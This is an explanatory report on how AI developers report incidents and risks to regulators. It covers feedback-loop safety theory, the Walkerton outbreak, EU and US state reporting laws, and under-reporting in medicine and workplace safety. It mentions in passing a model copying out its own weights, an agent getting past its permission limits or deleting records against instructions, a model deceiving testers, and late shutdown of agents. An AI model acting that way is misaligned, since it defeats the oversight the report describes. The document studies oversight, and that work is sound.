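# Why reports from AI developers to regulators and the public often fail

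## What is upward feedback, and why does a regulator depend on it?

Upward feedback is information about a system's condition that the people who build or run it send to those who oversee it. For example, an airline tells an aviation authority about an engine that stopped in flight, and a hospital tells a medicines agency about a patient's reaction to a drug. In artificial intelligence, the sender is usually a developer (a company that trains an AI model) or an operator (an organisation that runs an AI system in its own product or work). Some laws now require developers to send part of this information, and companies volunteer more. Regulators and the public depend on it because they have few other ways to learn about an AI system's condition.

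A town's water supply is a simpler case of the same dependence. In May 2000 bacteria from farm manure entered the drinking water of Walkerton, Ontario, a town of 4,800 people. Seven died and more than 2,300 fell ill. The local health unit had the power to tell residents to boil their water. On 17 May a private laboratory told Stan Koebel, general manager of the town's water utility, that samples had tested positive for E. coli. On 19 May the health unit, which was investigating a cluster of sick children, called Koebel to ask whether anything was wrong with the water, and he said he thought it was "okay". The health unit kept reassuring callers and did not issue a boil-water warning until 21 May. In the official *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, O'Connor (2002) did not fault the health unit and concluded that an honest answer from Koebel would have brought the warning forward to 19 May and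 kept 300 to 400 people from falling ill.

### A correct rule and a wrong belief

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents of this sort as failures of control. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) sets out her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which starts from the feedback loop that engineers use to describe devices such as thermostats. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and acts again. The controller can be a device, a person or an organisation. It needs a goal, a way to change the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out the process's current state.

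A controller responds to its "process model", never directly to the process itself. The model covers how the process's variables relate to one another, what values they have now and how they can change. A thermostat's model may be a single number, and an inspector's is a set of beliefs. Feedback keeps the model accurate. Leveson writes that accidents most often come from a mismatch between the model and the actual process.

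Walkerton's health unit had a sound rule, which was to tell people to boil their water if it was contaminated. On 19 May the unit believed the water was probably clean, so under that rule it gave no warning. After private laboratories took over water testing in 1996, the unit had asked the environment ministry whether it would still hear of every bad result, and the ministry had assured it that it would, according to the Walkerton Inquiry. Yet the newest report of water trouble in the unit's files was more than two years old, as Leveson, Daouk and colleagues point out in *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*. A more cautious rule, such as warning the town on any suspicion, would have worked that week, but it would have produced false alarms in other weeks. An overseer that uses caution to make up for poor feedback has to accept those false alarms.

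Delay can cause the same error even when nobody hides anything. Contaminated water reached residents on or shortly after 12 May. The utility took its samples on 15 May, the laboratory received them on 16 May, and the test takes at least 24 hours. So an honest manager could have alerted the health unit on 17 May at the earliest, about five days after the contamination began and two days after the utility had switched off the well it came through. O'Connor found that continuous monitors at that well would have prevented the outbreak.

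Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the process at time *t*, *d* the feedback delay in days, and *r* the rule that assigns an action to each state. The controller carries out *r*(*x*(*t* − *d*)), but the right action is *r*(*x*(*t*)). The two actions are the same while the state stays constant, but they can differ if the state has crossed one of the rule's thresholds in the last *d* days. Suppose an AI developer updates its model every six weeks, and test reports take ten weeks to reach the regulator. Every report then describes a version that the developer has already replaced, even if the report was accurate when it was written.

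Feedback can also be prompt but measure the wrong thing. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and saw a signal that it had moved when it had not, because the designers had wired the signal to show only that power had reached the valve. Inspecting paperwork has the same weakness. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) recounts that before the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, Dutch inspectors checked each year that the company had the right written procedures but made only a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

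### The loop for AI

STAMP stacks these loops in levels, from the machine up to the legislature. Each level constrains the one below and needs a "measuring channel" to carry information back up. In a rough version for AI, the model is at the bottom. The developer trains it, restricts what it may do, and monitors it through tests and usage logs. The operator connects it to customers or staff and sees how it behaves only in that setting. The regulator places duties on both companies and learns about the model from their reports and any tests it can run itself. The legislature writes the statutes, funds the regulator, and gets feedback from government reports, hearings, lobbying and, in the worst case, accidents. The public votes, complains and sues based on company publications, journalism and its own experience.

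Information loses detail and becomes older as it is passed up. An engineer at the developer can read a log the afternoon it is recorded, while the regulator gets a selection from it some weeks later and the legislature gets a summary of that selection. Leveson notes that a common way to deal with such lags is to delegate decisions to the level nearest the process. AI regulators do this when they let developers write their own safety frameworks. But a regulator that delegates has to find out afterwards whether the developer did the work, so it needs more feedback than before.

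A regulator can get some of that feedback from sources other than the company. Walkerton's health unit finally acted on a hospital's tests of sick patients, and its own water samples confirmed the contamination two days later. Both sets of tests were independent of the utility, but they were done only because people were already ill. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models, partly to see for themselves how the models behave. But according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the institutes need close cooperation with the leading companies to get access to the models, and that closeness brings a risk of capture and less appetite for hard enforcement.

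Researchers have begun to apply Leveson's methods to AI. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Analysts name the losses to prevent, draw the control structure, list the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic developer whose staff use an AI coding agent. It reconstructs the company's controls from safety frameworks, statutes and system cards, which describe a model's tests, abilities and risks. These public sources contained fairly detailed information about technical controls but little about governance. Incident reporting was one of four control actions for which they named nobody responsible and specified no feedback channel.

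Carlucci and colleagues also list as an unsafe action a command to shut down an agent that comes too late because the warning sat in a queue or the company took too long to decide. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their monitoring of internal agents as a review that happens after a session ends. None of this proves that the loops are broken in practice, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that it does. The owners and channels may exist without outsiders being able to check. Their model also covers only the company, so it leaves out the regulator's own loop.

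A Dutch city uses a rule-based program to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) maps the program's control structure from the caseworker up to the national parliament and locates the weak spot near the bottom. The program's rights assessment asks for error metrics, and the answer given was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If officials also handle complaints one at a time and never add them up, nobody sees a pattern or asks the supplier for a correction. Parliament could then believe that the program worked when it didn't, even if its rules were good. This is a scenario, built from documents and sessions with eight participants, and the researchers found no evidence that the program had violated anyone's fundamental rights.

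### What there is to report

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of their internal models, meaning models they use in-house and have not released. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists model information, evaluation results and mitigation plans as information the developer may share with governments. A fuller list of status information must also include security, events and later changes.

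| Kind of information | Content | Who can observe it first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | What the model can do, dangerous tasks included | Anyone with access after release; before that, the developer and any testers it admits |
| Test results | Scores, test conditions, tests the developer ran and left out | The developer; outsiders can run their own tests on released models |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitors and limits, and how often they fail | Outsiders can probe a released model; only the developer sees overall failure rates |
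| Security | Protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of company systems | The developer |
| Internal use | Which unreleased models are running, on what tasks, with what permissions | The developer |
| Incidents | Harm or unintended behaviour | The developer, the operator or the people affected, depending on where it happens |
| Near misses | Events that could have caused harm but did not | Usually only the company where they happened |
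| Changes after release | Updates, new permissions, loosened limits | The developer; users may notice that something is different |

The clearest cases of information that only the developer has are its security, its internal use of models, the abilities of those models, and near misses inside the company. Some of this information does not concern a specific event. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slow drift in which staff grant one exception after another to an agent's permissions and delete alert rules that have never caught anything, while the review rules stay the same and the volume of agent-written code grows. Each step is reasonable, and an incident report would not capture any of them. Confirming the drift takes operational data collected over time, which only developers hold.

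The definition of "incident" matters because companies monitor and report what it covers, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes. One OECD definition, given in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), requires that an AI system caused harm or infringed human rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm". For upward feedback, it is more useful to define an incident broadly, as an event in which a system caused harm or behaved in a way its developer did not intend. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both, as when an agent tries to delete a customer's records against its instructions and a permission block stops it.

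People disagree about whether regulators should require reports of near misses. International aviation rules require investigation of them without blame, and the Basel II banking framework treats data on them as an input to risk management, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Such reports can help a regulator learn before anybody gets hurt. EU cybersecurity law, however, leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) finds this sensible, because much of what companies would send is noise and a mandatory system would need heavy investment. In AI, some near misses would be informative and others would be noise. An agent that gets past its restrictions resembles an aircraft that strays too close to another, but a filter that blocks a forbidden request is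 more like a firewall doing its job, which may happen thousands of times a day. A workable reporting duty has to distinguish between the two kinds. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that other security-critical sectors have done so, using clear criteria that still cover events that cause no harm.

### The five steps of a report

A regulator depends on people to report events to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how air traffic control supervisors pass incidents to the design, management, safety and legal teams, who then report to the regulator "if necessary". In general, reporting takes five steps, and information can stop at any of them, as the case of Walkerton shows, where there was trouble at all five.

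1. Somebody must notice the event. This fails when nobody measures: the utility's foreman skipped the chlorine checks on 13 and 14 May and wrote made-up readings in the log.
2. Somebody must class it as reportable. This fails when the person who sees it does not know the rule or reads it narrowly. Ontario's guideline, the Walkerton Inquiry explains, directed laboratories to notify the environment ministry of unsafe water; the laboratory had never heard of the guideline and considered its results confidential to the client.
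3. Staff must pass it up inside the firm. This fails when the facts stay with the people who have most to lose from them: the utility's elected commissioners did not know how their operators chlorinated the water.
4. The firm must send it in full and on time. This fails through delay, trimming or concealment: the health unit learned of the 17 May results on 23 May.
5. The recipient must use it. This fails when an official files the report or settles for an assurance. Between January and April 2000 a laboratory notified the ministry five times of bacteria in Walkerton's water; the ministry telephoned the utility, heard that repairs were under way, and did not tell the medical officer of health.

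Losses at these steps compound. The under-reporting rate is the share of reportable events that never reach the reporting system. If *p*₁ is the share of reportable events that somebody notices, *p*₂ the share of those that somebody classes correctly, and so on, this rate is 1 − *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄. If each step works nine times in ten, 34 per cent of events are lost before the regulator can act. After a fifth step of the same quality, only 59 per cent of events lead to any use. If each step works seven times in ten, 76 per cent are lost before the regulator can act.

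This makes a lack of reports hard to interpret. Suppose that five reportable events happen in an average year, independently and at a steady rate. If two-thirds of them reach the regulator, it will receive no reports about one year in 25. If one in ten reaches it, it will receive none about three years in five. A year without reports means little until somebody has estimated, from a source other than the reports, what share of events reaches the regulator.

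## What must AI developers tell governments, and what do they tell them voluntarily?

As of December 2026, laws in the European Union and California require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. China's deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter, but they come from network security rules that cover far more than AI. Much of the other information governments get about these models, including the results of their own pre-release tests, depends on voluntary agreements.

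Governments collect this information in three ways. Developers send periodic information on set dates or at fixed milestones, such as a model's release. They send event-driven information when something happens, and on-request information when the regulator asks for it.

If a company reports every six months and takes a month to prepare each report, the regulator's newest information from those reports is between one and seven months old. Reports triggered by an event can be much more recent, but the regulator receives them only if the company notices the event and classes it as reportable. Regulators can also request information without relying on the company's judgement about what matters, but they have to know enough to ask.

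The table below lists the main duties and voluntary arrangements. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. In the American laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

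| Law or arrangement | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Penalty | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and corrective measures | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Reports are confidential |
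| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Developers that sign the Code | The same, in more detail | The same | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | None of its own; Article 55 still applies | Reports are confidential; some summaries of risk documents |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (probably no effect before December 2027) | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Administrative fines | Reports are confidential |
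| California SB 53, incidents (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| California SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | As above | Exempt from public records law |
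| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Frontier developers; large ones for audits and internal use | Critical safety incidents, internal-use summaries, audit reports | State emergency agency; attorney general for incidents and audits | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger; 30 days for audits | Up to $3 million per violation | Redacted audit reports |
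| China's cybersecurity incident measures (since November 2025) | Network operators, including those that run AI services | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | Usually the provincial cyberspace administration | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Heavier punishment if concealment causes serious harm | No duty to publish |
| Testing before release | Developers that agree to it | Access to unreleased models | US and UK institutes | By agreement | None | Whatever the parties publish |

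### The European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is what a developer trains, and a system is a product that uses one, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their developers must track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay, though the Article doesn't set a specific number of days.

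The numbers come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) may sign as a way to show that they comply. Its Commitment 9 sets four deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out;
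- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law.

An account that gives only one of these figures is correct for only one type of harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives a range of two to 15 days "depending on the severity of the incident". That is close, but severity doesn't explain why a death has a longer deadline than a computer break-in. The deadlines make more sense as a ranking of urgency, since an authority may still be able to contain a break-in.

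The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved. A company that knows about a harm but has not yet connected it to its model is not late. To make the connection more likely, signatories agree to look through police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell operators and users where they can report. The Code also allows exceptions to the deadlines in "exceptional circumstances".

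A first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any actions the company recommends to the authorities, but the root cause analysis can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If it takes 70 days to resolve an incident, the AI Office might not have the complete analysis until day 130, although the updates should contain parts of it before then.

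Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) dates the Commission's form for these reports to 4 November 2025. The form's fields follow Commitment 9. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm expected a field showing whether a report was initial, intermediate or final, but did not find a clear one.

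The Code also provides for periodic reports. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it gives the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out the model's risks and the developer's case for accepting them. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim version. For its most capable models, the developer then sends an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. It must update the report sooner if something seriously undermines the case for accepting the risks, which the Code says can include a near miss. Otherwise, developers tell the AI Office about near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident.

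Signatories keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, so they can provide them on request. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

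### Has the EU postponed Article 73?

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of products. Their developers must report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. An unofficial copy of *Article 73* shortens the limit to ten days for a death and two days for the gravest cases. It also allows an incomplete first report and gives the authority seven days to act on what it receives. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that if an operator discovers an incident and cannot reach the developer, the operator must report it.

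The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act probably began formally in August 2026 but will apply to nobody until December 2027. The page for *Article 73* still gives a start date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended Act postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and is not postponed, but the duty depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which are in the postponed sections.

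The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. The guidance on Article 73 was also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus also changes who receives some of these reports. A developer that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority. The same applies to systems within very large online platforms. For the systems it supervises this way, the AI Office may inspect premises, copy records and question staff. It can ask for information by "simple request", which a company may decline, but any answer must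 be correct. It can also demand information by formal decision and fine a company for each day it fails to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This is much less than the EU Code requires. SB 53 doesn't require a root cause analysis or follow-up reports, though a developer may amend its report if it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

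Large frontier developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models. This is among the few legal duties anywhere that give a government regular information about AI systems that outsiders cannot examine. The duty covers a summary of "any" assessment, so the office learns what the company assessed and how it summarised the results.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the state can refuse a citizen's request for them. The exemption does not stop a company from publishing its own report. The state may also pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The office must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information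 about the incidents it has reviewed. California's list of required reports, under *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date.

New York signed its RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and reports must contain the same four items as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor's agreement with lawmakers lets a developer whose model another company has altered describe the limits of what it knows about an incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). BillTrack50's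 summary of the amending bill lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers will also pay towards the new office's costs. IRMI notes that only the state can bring a case, because the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they learn facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it occurred, so a company cannot wait until it is certain (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The limit is 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The state emergency agency will also receive regular summaries of risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate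 Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

Illinois also requires independent audits, which the other two states do not. The auditor will examine whether a large developer has substantially complied with the Act and explain each departure from it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state. The audit and safety framework requirements both begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which the Daily Herald put at up to $3 million per violation shortly before the governor signed the Act.

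Suppose an event in 2027 involves a death, meets the reporting test in all four places, and poses no further danger. A developer that has signed the EU Code would have to send a first report to New York and Illinois within three days, to the AI Office within 10, and to California within 15. It would probably write one report for the earliest deadline and adapt it for the others.

Federal action could change this. The National Law Review reported that President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. It could not repeal them, because only Congress or a court can displace a state statute, and New York and Illinois both later completed their laws in 2026. California's statute also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting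 rule that is at least as strict as the state's, which developers may then follow instead. Breaching the federal rule would then count as a breach of California law. But the federal rule would not have to require developers to send reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them.

### China and twenty other jurisdictions

AI companies' duties in China come from its rules on online content and network security. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI services, a company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The cybersecurity incident measures in the table apply to AI services because they run on networks. An attack that took an AI service offline could fall under those measures,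 but a model that deceived its testers without breaching a network or producing illegal content would probably fall under neither set of rules.

For countries that host no frontier developer, the best evidence comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. It lists 27 "operative" provisions on reporting serious incidents, but that count includes recommendations, promises to build a reporting system, and bills that have not passed. It also records 78 confirmed absences, where the researchers looked for a rule and established that there was none. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had no reporting duty, while France and Germany had only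 the EU's.

Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty needs four parts to be enforceable: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU rules, Article 73 and the amendment that sends some of its reports to the AI Office. The third is a Brazilian resolution that gives the judiciary 72 hours to report failures of the generative AI it uses. Nineteen provisions state no consequence. Article 55 carries fines but has no deadline, and they write that a duty without one "has no point at which it can be breached". This is slightly overstated, because the AI Office could still argue that a delay of several months was undue, though a fixed deadline would let it establish a breach just by counting the days.

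Nine of the 27 provisions put the duty on the AI developer or supplier. The survey counts three of those as binding and in force, all in EU law: Article 55, Article 73 and the amendment to Article 73. If Article 73 binds nobody before December 2027, Article 55 is the only provision that currently binds a developer.

Elsewhere the duty usually falls on organisations that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. Korea has a general AI statute with binding duties on developers, but its reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Three of India's five provisions use existing channels for cyber incidents or online platforms, and two of them set a six-hour deadline. Using an existing channel is quick to arrange, and the regulator already knows the firms. But the channel usually keeps its original criteria for what must be reported, so an AI failure that causes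 no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may not require a report, however much harm it does. Israel avoided this problem in one case by telling financial firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion.

Indian policy documents argue against penalties. A proposed national incident database would accept reports without threat of punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. India was the only jurisdiction in the survey to leave out penalties on purpose.

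None of the twenty imposes a binding duty to report near misses or requires anyone to combine reports from different developers. If models from three companies failed in the same way, the authorities would receive three separate reports, possibly in three countries, and no official would have the job of comparing them.

### What developers volunteer

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. Because the developer grants the access, it decides which models the testers see and when they see them.

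Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test unreleased models on similar terms. Schwab and colleagues report evaluators' complaints that their access is inconsistent and that they get only days, not weeks, to run their tests. They also found that almost none of the government evaluation bodies in their survey, which includes the UK's, has the power to act on its findings. The AI Office does have legal powers, and it has hired METR to help with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of an AI system.

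In July 2023 seven American companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would share information with governments and each other about managing AI risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies went further and agreed to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details they could not publish. Neither promise set a schedule for sharing information or a minimum for what it had to include.

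Companies also publish information that governments can read. They publish a system card when they release a model, and a safety framework that sets out in advance how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. The sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish such frameworks, and California has since required large frontier developers to do so. New York will do the same in January 2027 and Illinois a year later. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office their full framework and publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

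## How much goes unreported in other safety-critical industries?

The laws on AI incidents are too new for anyone to know what share of events developers will report. Medicine, workplace safety and the car industry have had reporting systems for much longer, and researchers estimate that those systems miss from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths of events.

### How to count what nobody reported

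The most direct way to measure under-reporting is to find the events independently and then look for each one in the reporting system. Reviewers might read the full medical records of a random sample of patients, list every harm they find, and ask the hospital whether staff had reported it. The share of harms that weren't reported is an estimate of the under-reporting rate. This method is expensive, and it misses any harm that the records don't mention, so the true rate may be higher.

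Capture-recapture needs only two incomplete lists of the same kind of event. It comes from biology, where a researcher marks a catch of fish, releases them, and sees how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose 60 events are in the official reports, 50 are in a second source such as insurance claims, and 15 are in both. The official reports contain 15 of the second source's 50 events, or 30 per cent. If they also contain 30 per cent of all events, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. In general,

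*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different events, so 105 are in neither.

The formula is right only if the lists are independent, meaning that events on one list are just as likely as other events to be on the second. Often they aren't independent, because conspicuous events tend to get onto both. Suppose that 100 of the 200 events are conspicuous, with a 50 per cent chance of being in the official reports and a 40 per cent chance of being in the second source, while the other 100 have a 10 per cent chance of being in each. On average the lists still have 60 and 50 events, but the overlap is now 21, so the formula gives 143, which is 57 too few. The estimate is too high if events on one list are less likely to be on the other, for instance because people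 who have told one office see no need to tell another, or if researchers fail to recognise that two records describe the same event.

### Deaths and injuries at work

Norwegian employers must notify the Labour Inspection Authority when an accident at work kills an employee. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) tested capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, on deaths from 2000 to 2003. The authority's register had 171 deaths, the national mortality register had 141, and 98 were on both, which gives an estimated total of 246. The two registers contained 214 different deaths, so the estimate implies that 32 were missing from both, and two registers of compensation claims did contain exactly 32 more.

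The exact match is partly luck. Pairing the authority's register with one of the compensation registers gave 265 instead, and the other compensation register covered only about 80 per cent of the insurance market, so some deaths may be missing from all four registers. Still, the authority had recorded no more than about 70 per cent of deaths at work, even though the country has a reputation for good registers. It had missed deaths in road traffic, health and social services, and the military.

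*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) used the same method on injuries in Sweden in 2013. It compared the official register, which gets its reports from employers, with an insurer's records, which come directly from workers. Together, the two sources contained 82,949 different injuries. An estimated 15 per cent of injuries to workers in secure jobs were missing from both, compared with 23 per cent for workers in the most insecure and badly paid jobs. These figures are probably too low, because the study left out the self-employed and companies with fewer than ten employees, and because workers who tell their employer about an injury are probably also more likely to make an insurance claim.

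### Medicines, hospitals and nursing homes

Reporting of adverse drug reactions depends largely on doctors, nurses and pharmacists who report them voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the results lay between 82 and 98 per cent. The median describes a typical study, so it doesn't mean that 94 per cent of all reactions went unreported.

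The review is now 20 years old. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) updated the research on causes in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, but did not set out to produce a new rate. More recent articles still give similar numbers, such as the "up to 95%" in *Hospital Pharmacists' Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*. Some reactions are missed before anyone decides whether to report them. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 43 of the 55 health professionals who had never reported a reaction had never noticed one to report.

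The best evidence on hospitals comes from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Its reviewers identified harm to a national sample of patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), HHS OIG checked 293 of these events and found that staff had entered only 40, or 14 per cent, in the hospital's incident system. Hospital administrators said staff probably hadn't thought of most of the others as reportable.

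Even fewer events reached an outside authority. State rules required reports on 35 of the 293 events, and hospitals reported three events to the states, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

HHS OIG repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, or 35 per cent, and missed 49 per cent. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16 per cent. The drop in missed events from 86 per cent in the earlier study to 49 per cent therefore overstates the improvement. The newer study also explicitly counted surveillance systems other than incident reports, so part of the improvement may come from a broader definition of capture.

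Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of those 94 events to an outside body, and the hospitals reported five. If hospitals capture reportable events about as often as other events, roughly 12 per cent of reportable events reached the authorities (0.35 × 5/15). The 2008 figure was about 9 per cent. Both samples are small, and HHS OIG counted "don't know" as not reported, but on these numbers a decade of better detection inside hospitals did little to increase the share of reportable events that reached the authorities.

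Nursing homes are a more worrying case, because the federal government publishes fall rates and star ratings based on what they report. They must record residents' serious falls in assessments that they send to the government. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) checked these assessments against hospital bills and found that homes had left out 18,369 of 42,236 falls that had put a resident in hospital. The homes with the lowest published fall rates had left out almost two-thirds of their falls, compared with about a third at the homes with the highest rates. Some of this difference is expected, because leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate, but families comparing homes may be choosing the ones that report the smallest share of their falls. One home in New York had reported three of 13 such falls, and it had five stars and a published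 rate of 1.3 per cent, against a national average of 3.4 per cent.

### Honda's missing claims

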